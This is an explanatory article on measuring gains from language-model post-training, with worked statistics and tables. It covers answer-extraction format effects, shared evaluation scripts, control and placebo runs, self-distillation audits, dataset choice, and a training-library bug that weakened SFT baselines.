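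The test used multiple-choice questions from outside mathematics. When asked about a runner's average speed, the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model put a B in a box. Both answers are correct, but an extractor that accepts only boxed answers credits only the trained model. On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test, the measured gain was 30.6 points with that extractor. It was 9.8 points when the same outputs were scored with an extractor that also accepts clearly stated answers outside a box.

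Let $h$ be the original extractor and $\omega$ the one that reads both places. The *format gain* is the part of the reported gain that disappears on re-scoring:

$$
D = \bigl[S(M_T,h)-S(M_0,h)\bigr] - \bigl[S(M_T,\omega)-S(M_0,\omega)\bigr]
$$

Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three benchmarks, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of it was format gain. Asking for the box in the prompt lowered that share only from 82% to 79%. Lyu also had language models read a sample of the replies without knowing which model had written them, and this gave a share of 77%. When different public extractors were applied to the same outputs, the largest and smallest reported gains were typically 15 points apart.

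The 82% isn't an estimate for published results in general, because Lyu wrote the prompts and applied box-reading extractors to benchmarks where the extractors' own projects don't use them. It also covers only comparisons with a clear gain, and including every non-zero gain lowers it to 75%. A 32-billion-parameter pair showed almost no format gain, because its starting model already used the box when asked. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both models boxed nearly every answer that the second extractor could read, and the format gain was close to zero for extractors that read the box. So missed boxes probably don't explain much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 15-point gap on MATH-500, and prompts and runaway replies are more likely causes.

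All the starting models in these pairs were pretrained, but an extractor can also miss an instruction-tuned model's answers, as it did with Li's 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. That model's strict GSM8K score was 10.69%, about 52 points below its flexible score. The strict score looked suspect because the 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 31.16% and the 7-billion-parameter model 75.82%, and a model between them in size would hardly be expected to score lowest.

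The extraction rule also affects which method looks best. At 7 billion parameters, Li found that SimPO scored 85.82% and SFT 76.42% under strict extraction, a lead of 9.4 points. Under the flexible rule, SimPO scores 4.9 points lower and SFT 3.9 points higher, so the lead shrinks to 0.6 points, at about 80.9% to 80.3%. Li attributes SimPO's rise from last place in the smaller models to first place here mainly to model size, with format contributing. But format accounts for nearly all of SimPO's lead over SFT at this size. The flexible rule may not be right either, since it can pick up a stray number that a model wrote after its answer.

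### Two graders, two gaps

After finding the answer, a grader still has to check whether it matches the key, which is difficult when the same fraction can be written several ways in LaTeX. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions and scored their MATH-500 answers with two graders. A problem counted as solved if any of 20 attempts was correct. The gaps below are the instruction-tuned score minus the pretrained one.

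| Model | Standard grader: pretrained | Instruct | Gap | Math-Verify: pretrained | Instruct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.8 | 73.4 | −12.4 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.8 | 78.0 | −10.8 | 85.2 | 84.4 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 52.6 | 59.8 | +7.2 | 53.2 | 56.8 | +3.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | +0.4 | 89.0 | 88.6 | −0.4 |

Instruction tuning appears to harm both Qwen models under the standard grader, but nearly all of that apparent harm disappears under Math-Verify. Math-Verify also makes mistakes. Munjal and colleagues found that it rejected a correct answer of 1/4 because the reply used a different LaTeX command for the fraction. Both graders rejected "C" when the answer key had the letter in brackets. Reading a few dozen answers that a grader marked wrong is slow, but it catches errors that two graders share.

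Their larger claim, that pretrained models beat instruction-tuned ones on GSM8K when the prompt has no worked examples, is much less secure. In that setting, Llama 3 70B scored 90.8% pretrained and 58.2% instruction-tuned. With eight examples, the scores were 95.4% and 91.5%. But the test procedures differed. The pretrained models made 20 attempts, each beginning with a different token, and a small language model extracted the answers. The instruction-tuned models had to write their whole reply in JSON's strict format and sampled at a temperature of 0.05, so their 20 attempts were probably almost identical.

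Without examples, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-0.6B scored 84.8% on these school problems, while Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters, scored 67.6%. The far larger model is unlikely to be worse at school arithmetic. The format or the sampling is a more plausible cause of its low score, and the eight examples may have helped mainly by fixing the format.

### One script for both models, and the best setting for each

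The same script should test the starting model and the treated model, with the same questions, prompt, sampling settings, output limit and grader. Hardware and software should match too, which is one more reason not to copy a starting score from another paper. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran one model on five computer clusters, its AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points. Another model, s1.1-7B, scored 22.2% in one evaluation package and 17.7% in a second.

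The same script can still send different text to the two models, because it usually loads the chat template that comes with each checkpoint. Open-Reasoner-Zero, one of the RL projects in Lyu's study, released its trained model with a different template from its starting model's. If the templates differ, the researcher should test each model with both templates, where the models can use them.

Testing both models with the same prompt and answer format can still favour the treated model. Developers often use the ones from its training, which the starting model may never have seen. In the rental-contract example, a shared prompt made a 5-point loss look like a 9-point gain, so researchers should also test each model at its own best setting.

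Both gains are worth reporting. The gain under a shared prompt matters to users who will type that prompt and never tune it, while the gain at each model's best setting is a better guide to whether training made the model more capable. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing temperature and top-p separately for each model and then keeping them fixed across tasks. The search for the best settings has to be equally thorough for both models, or the comparison at those settings will be biased.

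### Seven papers with doubtful starting scores

In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. These included the paper on training with one example, three papers that rewarded a model for its own confidence, and *Spurious Rewards*. Chandak and colleagues compared the starting model's score in each paper with its score in the official Qwen release or as reported by Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the papers, the starting score was so low that they considered the size of the improvement unclear. In several, the trained model scored lower than the starting model had elsewhere.

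Some of the official Qwen scores came from prompts with worked examples, while some of the trained models were tested without any. Chandak and colleagues concede that this comparison isn't entirely fair, but argue that a method meant to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt, which requires no training.

*Spurious Rewards* tested RLVR on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, some of them unrelated to whether the answer was correct, and reported a gain of 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards. Such meaningless rewards help Qwen but often fail on other model families. The table compares three of the trained models with the two higher scores for the untrained model, treating the reported starting score as exactly 49.

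| Reward in training | Reported gain | Implied final score | Against 64.3 (no worked example) | Against 75.4 (one worked example) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.4 | 70.4 | +6.1 | −5.0 |
| Correct format only | 16.4 | 65.4 | +1.1 | −10.0 |
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 77.8 | +13.5 | +2.4 |

The 21.4-point gain shrinks to about 6 points when measured against the better starting score, and disappears when measured against the score from the worked example. But both comparisons use one script for the trained model and another for the untrained model, which was the main objection in the online discussion of the essay. A critic pointed out that the evidence is equally consistent with two possibilities. A better script might help only the starting model, which would shrink the gain, or it might add 15 points to every model, which would leave the gain at 21.4.

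The essay's writers agreed that re-testing all the models in one set-up would be ideal, but as far as they knew, the papers hadn't released their trained weights. They asked that future papers publish the model's individual outputs. They said their main point was the narrower one that if different inference settings can produce the higher accuracy, it is doubtful that the training improved reasoning. The critic thought this reasonable and suggested concluding that the papers offer too little evidence for their conclusions, a milder verdict than the essay had seemed to give.

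The reply doesn't fully answer the objection. A fair comparison with what the starting model could do without training gives the trained model its best settings too, and nobody had tried that. But a good script is unlikely to raise the trained models' scores by the full 15 points. That would put the model trained on random rewards at about 86% and the one trained on correct answers at about 93%, whereas the developer's own instruction-tuned version reached 82.9% in the script that gave the starting model 64.3%. The true gain from random rewards on a good script is therefore probably below 21.4 points, but it could be well above 6 if the script adds part of those 15 points to the trained model's score.

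### A standardised re-test

Hochlehnert and colleagues had done this kind of re-test for other models. They ran starting models and trained models through one evaluation package on one type of GPU, with suitable chat templates and sampling settings tuned for each method. They used six mathematics benchmarks, with ten runs per model on the small ones and three on the rest. The limit was 32,768 tokens, or 4,096 for the Qwen2.5-Math models. Some of the results, in percent:

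| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B** | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS2 (RL) | 31.3 | 22.7 | 84.1 |
| DeepScaleR (RL) | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| **Start: Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo (RL) | 22.7 | 10.7 | 76.9 |
| LIMR (RL) | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero (RL) | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| **Start: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct** | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
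| s1.1 (SFT) | 19.0 | 21.0 | 80.8 |
| OpenThinker (SFT) | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |

The three models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 12 to 15 points higher on MATH-500 than the starting model, measured the same way. So reinforcement learning can produce a substantial gain over a properly measured starting model. This gain is about half the 28.8 points that *Spurious Rewards* reports for training on correct answers, though the training recipes also differ.

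The results are less encouraging for models that had already been through post-training. DeepSeek made its 1.5-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on reasoning generated by the much larger R1. The Open-RS project had claimed gains of 10 to 15 points over this DeepSeek model on several benchmarks, but in the re-test, none of the three Open-RS models was significantly better than it. Hochlehnert and colleagues found a robust improvement across benchmarks for only one of the RL methods tried on the DeepSeek model, DeepScaleR.

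However, some gains over an instruction-tuned model remain even with better measurement. OpenThinker, which was fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 11 points higher than that model on MATH-500 and 18 points higher on AIME 2024. The improvement looks real, but it may come more from the data than from the training procedure, because the training data contained reasoning written by a stronger model.

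Even this script may have underestimated one starting model. The pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 3.3% on MATH-500 and zero on both AIME tests, while its instruction-tuned version scored 57.5% on MATH-500. After RL, the pretrained model scored 12.0% on MATH-500. When Lyu ran the same pretrained model with a limit of 2,048 tokens, almost all its replies reached the limit. If something similar happened here, part of the 8.7-point gain may come from the model learning to end its replies. Reading a few of its replies from before RL would show whether they also ran on until the limit.

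## Control runs that separate the method from its ingredients

Careful measurement can show how large a gain is without showing what caused it. Developers of a new method usually collect new training data, often with help from a stronger model that writes or grades the answers. They also train the model for extra steps, and it may end up writing longer answers, which take more computation. Any of these could raise the score even if the method's new idea has no effect.

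A *control run* keeps everything except one ingredient of the method. If a method combines a new loss function with a new dataset, a control run can train on the same dataset with an older loss. The difference between the full method's score and the control's is then the contribution of the new loss, at least on that dataset.

| What comes with the method | Control run | If the control scores as high as the method |
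|---|---|---|
| A prompt that suits the treated model | The starting model with a good system prompt or worked examples | The gain didn't require training |
| New data | SFT on the same data, or DPO if the data are preference pairs | The data explain the gain |
| A stronger teacher that writes answers | SFT on the starting model's own correct answers to the same questions | The teacher's answers added nothing |
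| A stronger reward model | An older method using the same reward model | The reward model explains the gain |
| Extra training steps | The same number of updates on the model's own answers, or with a placebo reward | Almost any further training would have done |
| Longer answers, more computation | Several attempts by the starting model at the same total cost | The computation explains the gain |

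A control that scores lower than the method is harder to interpret, because a badly run control also scores lower.

### Controls without training

The easiest control to run is a written instruction. If a method trains a model to admit uncertainty, the researcher should first ask the starting model to do so in its system prompt, trying many wordings on questions outside the test. The next control is to put worked examples in the prompt. These should come from the method's own training data, so that the prompted model and the trained model learn from the same material.

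*IA2* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2025) made this comparison on the pretrained Qwen3-4B, using four examples per task either in the prompt or for SFT. On the sentiment of film reviews, prompting scored 85.4% and SFT 65.2%. On true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning, prompting scored 66.0% and SFT 52.4%. The two scored about the same on science questions. SFT sometimes transferred better to a different dataset. With film reviews as the examples, SFT scored 68.4% on financial news and prompting 41.9%.

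Four examples is a hard setting for SFT, and a pretrained model can gain more from a prompt than an instruction-tuned model can. Even so, the results show how much the choice of control matters. The method Mishra and colleagues proposed first trains the model to imitate the internal activations it has when the examples are in the prompt, then applies SFT. On the true-or-false questions it scored 62.4%, 10 points better than SFT alone and 3.6 points worse than putting the four examples in the prompt.

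Prompting did much worse in a study of conversational tone. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and counted a reply as conversational if it scored at least 60 on the Flesch reading-ease formula. With only 100 training examples, most fine-tuned versions met that threshold in over 90% of their replies. The starting model consistently failed to adopt the tone, even with instructions in its system prompt.

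Marquardt and Brule trained the model only on answers that scored at least 75 on the readability formula later used to test it. A better-matched comparison would have given the starting model some of those answers in its prompt, or had it write several replies and kept the most readable. It's still plausible that training is more reliable than an instruction for a habit that has to appear in every reply.

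In *best-of-N sampling*, the researcher draws $N$ answers from the starting model and keeps one, chosen by majority vote or with a reward model. To compare the models at equal compute, the researcher sets $N$ to roughly the number of tokens the treated model writes per question divided by the number the starting model writes. If the treated model writes 4,000 tokens and the starting model 1,000, the starting model gets four attempts, or fewer if choosing between them takes a lot of compute.

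When a method uses a reward model in training, the best-of-$N$ control should use the same reward model to select among the $N$ answers. If the control then matches the method, the gain probably came from the reward model's scores, and training built those preferences into the weights. Training can still be worthwhile, since generating one answer takes less compute than generating $N$.

Papers often report pass@$N$ instead, the share of questions for which at least one of $N$ attempts is correct. This is the best-of-N score with a perfect selector, so it is a ceiling. If the model has probability $p$ of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

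$$
1-(1-p)^N
$$

A model with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly would solve 97% of them within four attempts, while a model that always gets the same 60% right and always fails the rest would stay at 60%. Both have the same average single-attempt accuracy, so the researcher has to draw the samples to find out how strong this control is.

### Controls with training

A team that can do only one extra training run should usually use it to train an established method on the new data. That means SFT for worked answers and DPO for preference pairs, or perhaps SFT on the preferred answers as a simpler alternative. If the established method does as well as the new one, the team has found a good dataset, which is useful but doesn't show that the new method is better.

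One control is SFT on the starting model's own correct answers. The researcher samples several answers to each training question, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest. The model learns the task and its format without any text from a stronger model. If this control performs as well as the new method, the new method has probably just increased how often the model gives correct answers it could already produce. The control works best where a program can check the answers. Elsewhere, a judge or reward model has to select them, and its judgement becomes another ingredient.

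A *placebo* run repeats the whole procedure with a signal that carries no information. In reinforcement learning, the reward can be a coin flip, like the random rewards given to Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In preference optimisation, the researcher can randomly swap the better and worse answers. If the score rises as much as it does with the real signal, the real signal's content can't be the reason for the gain. If the placebo has no effect, the information in the signal probably matters.

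For DPO, one can predict roughly what a placebo should do. Let $z$ be the quantity inside the $\sigma$ of the DPO loss. If each order of a pair is equally likely, the expected loss is

$$
-\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\log\sigma(z)+\log\sigma(-z)\bigr]
$$

which is smallest at $z=0$, where training starts. Random labels therefore give the model no consistent direction to move in, though it can still memorise individual pairs. A large gain from randomly labelled pairs would be good reason to suspect something else in the set-up.

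### A worked example

Suppose a starting model scores 60 on some test and 64 with the best prompt anyone has found. SFT on the new method's data gives 66 and the new method gives 68, both measured with the original prompt. The headline gain is 8 points, and it splits into adjacent differences:

$$
68-60=(64-60)+(66-64)+(68-66)=4+2+2
$$

The new method's 2-point gain over SFT is the evidence for the new objective. The good prompt alone gives the first 4 points, half of the 8-point headline gain, without any training. The middle 2 points are the difference between SFT with the original prompt and the good prompt without SFT, so they don't measure what SFT adds to a model that already has the good prompt.

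The parts always add up to the total because the intermediate scores cancel. If SFT had scored 59, the split would have been 4 − 5 + 9, which is also 8. A correct sum therefore doesn't show that the parts are meaningful.

To learn what SFT adds to the prompt, the team has to test the SFT model with the best prompt as well. Suppose it scores 67. The four scores form a two-by-two design:

| | Original prompt | Best prompt | Effect of the prompt |
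|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting model** | 60 | 64 | +4 |
| **After SFT** | 66 | 67 | +1 |
| **Effect of SFT** | +6 | +3 | |

If the team adds the prompt first, the prompt gets credit for 4 points and SFT for 3. If it adds SFT first, SFT gets 6 and the prompt 1. Both orders add up to 7, and neither is the true one. Averaging them gives 2.5 for the prompt and 4.5 for SFT, which is tidy but hides the overlap. The overlap appears in the *interaction*:

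$$
I = 67-66-64+60=-3
$$

A negative interaction means the two ingredients partly duplicate each other's effects, perhaps because both get the model to use the expected answer format. An interaction of zero means their effects add. A positive interaction means each works better with the other, as when training teaches a model to follow a kind of instruction it used to ignore.

The new method needs the same test. If it also scores 68 with the best prompt, its lead over SFT falls from 2 points to 1, and its gain over the starting model falls from 8 to 4. Differences this small may also be noise.

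The same layout can separate a method from its data. Meng and colleagues came close to this in their experiments with two reward models. The stronger reward model added 7.9 points to DPO's score and 9.0 to SimPO's, an interaction of only 1.1 points. The better labels and the better loss seem to have helped almost independently, though SimPO's settings also changed.

Testing every combination of five ingredients takes 32 runs, so most teams remove one ingredient at a time from the finished method, which is called ablation. Ablation underestimates the effects of ingredients that overlap. In the example, removing the prompt from the prompted SFT model lowers the score by 1 point and removing SFT lowers it by 3, yet adding both raised it by 7.

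### An audit of self-distillation

On-policy self-distillation trains a model without a stronger teacher. The model, called the student, writes an answer. A frozen copy of the model acts as the teacher. It receives the problem, a worked solution and the student's answer so far, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the student improves, the worked solution is a natural explanation.

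Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested that explanation on three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. These models were already post-trained, and their *thinking*, the long reasoning they produce before an answer, can be turned on or off. The largest lasting gains came when the teacher had thinking on and the student had it off.

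Qiu and Agarwal then hid the solution from the teacher and changed nothing else. After 20 updates, students whose teacher had seen the solution led by 1 to 2 points. After 100 updates, students whose teacher hadn't seen it scored higher on five sets of competition problems, by 1.4 points for the smallest model, 15.2 for the middle one and 8.6 for the largest. The 1.4-point difference could be chance. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the teacher's thinking mode, and the student may be learning to do without a thinking block some of what it could already do with one.

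Comparison with the untrained starting model supports the same conclusion. That model scores 60.4% with thinking on, while the better 4-billion-parameter students reached about 44% with thinking off. The trained model might still be useful where long reasoning costs too much. But with thinking on, students of either teacher scored between 60% and 61%, about the same as the starting model.

The solution did help the teacher, but little of that benefit reached the student. On problems that the 4-billion-parameter model had failed in twelve attempts, the teacher solved 1.1% alone, 1.7% with a solution to some other problem, and 64.2% with the right solution. The irrelevant solution controls for the extra text in the prompt and rules out the idea that any solution-like text would have helped.

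Qiu and Agarwal also tried training directly on corrections. GPT-5.6-Sol found the error in a failed attempt and wrote a hint. The teacher then continued from the error, given the hint and the solution. SFT on these corrections made the 4-billion-parameter model clearly worse. One possible reason was repetition, since the 48 updates went through only 100 examples about fifteen times. Two controls tested this explanation and a related one.

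| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Average on five competition sets | Replies cut off at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 2.6% |
| Corrections | 53.2% | 0.2% |
| Its own correct answers to the same questions | 59.7% | 3.0% |
| Its own recoveries from 76 of the errors | 59.5% | 3.2% |
| Corrections of those 76 errors only | 53.2% | 0.2% |

The *matched-SFT* control used the same questions, number of updates and cap on answer length, but trained on the starting model's own correct answers. The score fell by less than a point, so repetition alone doesn't explain the larger fall. However, the corrections began partway through a flawed attempt, while the model's own answers began from the question. The *same-prefix* control removed this difference by starting both runs from the same flawed text and training on continuations of equal length. The runs still ended more than 6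 points apart, which points to the content of the corrections as the cause. The corrections may have taught the model to finish too soon, since almost none of its replies reached the length limit afterwards.

The pattern was weaker in the 8-billion-parameter model, which lost 2.4 points with corrections and gained 0.9 with its own answers. Qiu and Agarwal ran the same-prefix control only on the smaller model.

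The controls lead to a different conclusion on the narrower task of recovering from an error. On 25 held-out questions, the 4-billion-parameter starting model recovered 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.7% after SFT on corrections and 88.3% after SFT on its own answers. The two SFT scores are too close to tell apart, so SFT of either kind may have caused the drop. Giving the starting model a hint about the error raised its score to 96.5%, but GPT-5.6-Sol wrote each hint with access to the solution, so a user couldn't prepare such a prompt in advance.

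Worked solutions can still be useful for training. When teacher and student both have thinking on, a teacher without the solution is identical to the student, so the loss is zero and the student doesn't change. Any effect in this set-up therefore depends on the solution. Standard self-distillation finished 1.9 to 3.6 points below the starting models in this set-up, while a variant that discounts the part of the teacher's signal coming only from the solution finished 0.7 to 1.9 points above them.

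*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares 16 kinds of information that a teacher might see, on tasks where the model acts in an environment over several steps. Training with some of them outperformed matched runs of GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, though the benefit depended on the student. The most useful kinds included more than a correct solution, such as observations from the environment or advice about the student's mistakes. But measuring what the information itself contributed also requires a run without it.

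### A stronger SFT control

Textbooks and worked solutions usually leave out most of the reasoning behind them. *Next-chunk reasoning* trains a model on such text with reinforcement learning. The model reads part of a passage, writes out its reasoning, predicts what comes next, and earns a reward if the prediction matches. Four of five published versions beat SFT on the same text, and the fifth was not compared with SFT.

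Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* that SFT on terse solutions alone was too weak a control, because it disrupts the habit of reasoning at length, which the later RLVR stage needs. They therefore added *mixed SFT*, which trains on 421,000 terse solutions and 152,000 long ones written by DeepSeek-V3.2. Every model started from the pretrained Qwen3-30B-A3B and finished with the same RLVR stage. The scores are averages over six sets of competition problems.

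| Training before RLVR | Score after RLVR |
|---|---|
| SFT on long solutions only | 59.0 |
| The same, then next-chunk reasoning, predicting tokens | 64.2 |
| The same, then next-chunk reasoning, predicting sentences | 63.6 |
| SFT on terse solutions, then on long ones | 51.7 |
| Mixed SFT | 67.4 |

Predicting tokens scores 5.2 points higher than SFT on long solutions only, but the two runs differ in both method and data, because the control isn't trained on the terse solutions. Mixed SFT, which includes them, scores 3 points higher than next-chunk reasoning. Both versions of next-chunk reasoning also took more than 60 times as many GPU hours as SFT on the same terse solutions.

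Reinforcement learning is slow, so it covered much less of the text than mixed SFT, which might have won only because it trained on more. To check this, Tang and colleagues inserted next-chunk reasoning between mixed SFT and RLVR. The average on four of the competition sets fell from 69.9 to 68.8 with tokens and 68.6 with sentences, so next-chunk reasoning didn't help a model that had already learned from the whole collection. This doesn't show how next-chunk reasoning would have done alone on the same amount of text, which would take a lot of compute to test.

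The result of "SFT on the same data" can also depend heavily on the order of training. Training on the terse solutions first and the long ones afterwards scores almost 16 points lower than training on a mix of both. Compared with that sequential version, next-chunk reasoning would have looked 12 points better than SFT.

The timing of the test mattered just as much. Before RLVR, mixed SFT averaged 24.6, about half the score of SFT on long solutions, because its answers switched between formats. RLVR fixed the switching. If Tang and colleagues had judged the recipes before RLVR, they would have rejected their best one. They tried only one mixing ratio and trained only on mathematics. They also started from a pretrained model, so an instruction-tuned one might respond differently.

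### One algorithm, several datasets

The opposite design holds the algorithm fixed and changes the data. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on eight models that had already had SFT. They used the same settings for five public preference datasets and for UltraMix, their selection from all five. The table gives the change in the average over 14 benchmarks for two of these models.

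| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B (start: 50.1) | SmolLM-2 1.7B (start: 34.0) |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | +3.9 | +1.3 |
| ORPO | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| HelpSteer | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | +0.1 | −1.4 |
| UltraMix | +6.0 | +2.5 |

The same algorithm improved the Llama model's average score by anywhere from almost nothing to 6 points, depending on the dataset. A developer who trained a new method on UltraMix and compared it with DPO on HelpSteer could therefore report a lead of more than 5 points even if the new method were no better than DPO. The averages also hide large changes in opposite directions. Training on Code-Preference-Pairs raised the Llama model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 57.9 to 70.7 but lowered its score on the ARC-Challenge science questions from 55.0 to 45.1.

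The datasets differ in size as well as quality. With the same number of passes over the data, a larger dataset gives the model more updates, which may partly explain HelpSteer's poor results. Drawing an equal number of pairs from each dataset would remove that difference. Size can't explain UltraMix's lead over TuluDPO, because UltraMix is 30% smaller.

UltraMix also had the advantage of being revised using the benchmarks on which it was evaluated. Its first version gave the Llama model a score of 54.2, only 0.2 points above TuluDPO. Djuhera and colleagues then added mathematics, code and instruction-following pairs to improve results on the benchmarks where it lagged, and the score rose to 55.4 and then 56.0. The final mixture beat the other datasets on these benchmarks for all eight models, but some of its lead may come from fitting the mixture to the tests. A new set of benchmarks would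 give a better estimate of how much.

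## Giving rival methods a fair chance

A new method can outscore DPO on the same data without being better. Researchers often spend months on their own method and much less time on its rivals. A coding mistake or a poor learning rate in a rival's run makes the new method look better. Other teams may then copy the rival's low score into their own tables.

### A bug in a shared library

The usual recipe for teaching a model to reason is SFT on a stronger model's worked solutions, followed by RLVR. *Mixed-policy* methods combine the two in a single stage. The argument for mixing is that RLVR has nothing to reward when the model never solves a hard problem, while SFT alone does little to develop the model's own reasoning. LUFFY, for instance, adds one of the stronger model's solutions to each group of the model's own attempts, and HPT switches to SFT whenever all the attempts fail. Several teams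 reported that their mixed-policy methods beat the usual recipe.

Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that many of these teams had compared their methods with faulty SFT runs. The main fault was in DeepSpeed, a library that several popular training packages rely on. In each training update, the optimiser changes the model's weights using gradients calculated from a batch of dozens of examples. A GPU often can't process the whole batch at once, so the software splits it into micro-batches and adds up their gradients. To save GPU memory, DeepSpeed can keep the optimiser in the computer's main memory, but then it must copy the gradients there.

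From September 2024, DeepSpeed copied gradients to the optimiser only after the first micro-batch of each update. The GPU still added up the later gradients correctly, but the optimiser never received them. With eight micro-batches per update, seven-eighths of the examples would have had no effect on the model, and no error message would have appeared.

The second fault was in how some packages averaged the loss. Suppose micro-batch $k$ contains $n_k$ answer tokens with a total loss of $S_k$, and there are $K$ micro-batches. The correct average and the faulty one are

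$$
L_{\text{correct}} = \frac{\sum_k S_k}{\sum_k n_k}, \qquad L_{\text{faulty}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{S_k}{n_k}
$$

If one micro-batch has 100 answer tokens and another has 900, the faulty version weights the two micro-batches equally, so a token in the first counts nine times as much as a token in the second. The two formulas agree when every micro-batch has the same number of tokens. Pretraining code packs text to make the counts equal, and Limozin and colleagues trace the bug to that code. In SFT, answers vary in length, so almost every update is slightly wrong.

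The DeepSpeed bug affected only the SFT baselines. The teams had written their mixed-policy methods in the verl library, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, but some had run their baselines in packages that do. The averaging bug also affected mixed-policy methods, because early versions of verl had it too. Limozin and colleagues corrected it in the two mixed-policy methods they reran.

To measure the damage, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. They used OpenRLHF, one of the affected packages, and fixed the bugs separately and together. Each score is an average over six benchmarks and three training runs.

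| SFT run | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Optimiser fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl, for comparison | 53.8 |

Fixing the optimiser accounts for nearly all of the 5.7-point recovery. Fixing only the averaging adds 0.8 points, about as much as the score varied between runs, so the averaging bug may have had little or no effect here. The last row is the best evidence that the repair is complete, because separately written code reached almost the same score.

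The faulty SFT may also have led people to underestimate what a model could do. Earlier teams reported that Llama 3.1 8B couldn't follow the full prompt, so they gave it a simplified one. After correct SFT, the model followed the full prompt without trouble.

### The corrected comparison

Limozin and colleagues then ran the whole recipe, with 500 updates of reinforcement learning after the corrected SFT. They reran LUFFY and ReLIFT, which alternates between SFT and reinforcement learning, and took the scores of the other three methods from the original papers. They tested the two models on different sets of mathematics benchmarks, so the two models' scores aren't comparable.

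| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: other subjects | Llama 3.1 8B: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| Corrected SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY (rerun) | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT (rerun) | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| SRFT (as published) | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| Prefix-RFT (as published) | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| HPT (as published) | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |

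In mathematics, SFT followed by reinforcement learning beats the best mixed-policy method by 3.8 points on the Qwen model and 22.2 on the Llama model. On the other subjects, SRFT, which adds the SFT and reinforcement-learning losses together, leads by 2.6 points. About three-quarters of that lead comes from the GPQA science questions.

Limozin and colleagues measured the effect of the repairs only on the Qwen model, so the bug's share of the 22.2-point gap is unknown. Most of the gap more likely arose because Llama 3.1 8B had seen little mathematical reasoning in pretraining. After SFT, the model earned about 60% of the possible reward at the start of reinforcement learning, while LUFFY and ReLIFT never got above 30%. The Llama scores for SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT also come from runs with the simplified prompt.

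The 3.8-point lead over SRFT also needs some caution, because it compares a new measurement with a score that another team published. When Limozin and colleagues reran LUFFY, it scored 46.3 instead of the published 50.1, a difference as large as the lead. If their evaluation was stricter, it probably lowered their own scores too, and the true lead would be larger. But if their version of LUFFY was worse than the original, they may have treated LUFFY as unfairly as others had treated SFT. They ran LUFFY and ReLIFT only once each because of the cost, so we can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

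The amount of computation also complicates the result. Limozin and colleagues estimate that LUFFY took $6.65 \times 10^{19}$ arithmetic operations to train. By the same method, SFT with the full 500 updates would take about $14 \times 10^{19}$, roughly twice as many. They also tried a version with only 50 updates and a higher learning rate, which took $3.63 \times 10^{19}$ operations and scored 55.6 in mathematics, still 2.4 points above SRFT. This score is better evidence for the recipe than the 57.0, because extra computation can't explain why this version beat LUFFY.

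They also didn't try a mixed-policy method on a model that had already had proper SFT. They acknowledge that it might help there, although the papers proposing these methods present them as replacements for the two-stage recipe. Instruction-tuned models have usually had SFT already, so this untested combination is the relevant one for improving them.

### A weak rival without a bug

Poor training settings, rather than the bug, explain one weak baseline in this group. The SRFT team trained its SFT baseline with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, a tenth of what the LUFFY and ReLIFT teams used, and with twice the batch size. When Limozin and colleagues trained SFT with those settings, it averaged 48.3 on the six benchmarks from the repair experiment, compared with 53.8 under the LUFFY and ReLIFT settings. The poor settings therefore lowered the baseline's average about as much as the two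 bugs together, and correcting them cut SRFT's lead over SFT on these benchmarks from 7.6 points to 2.1.

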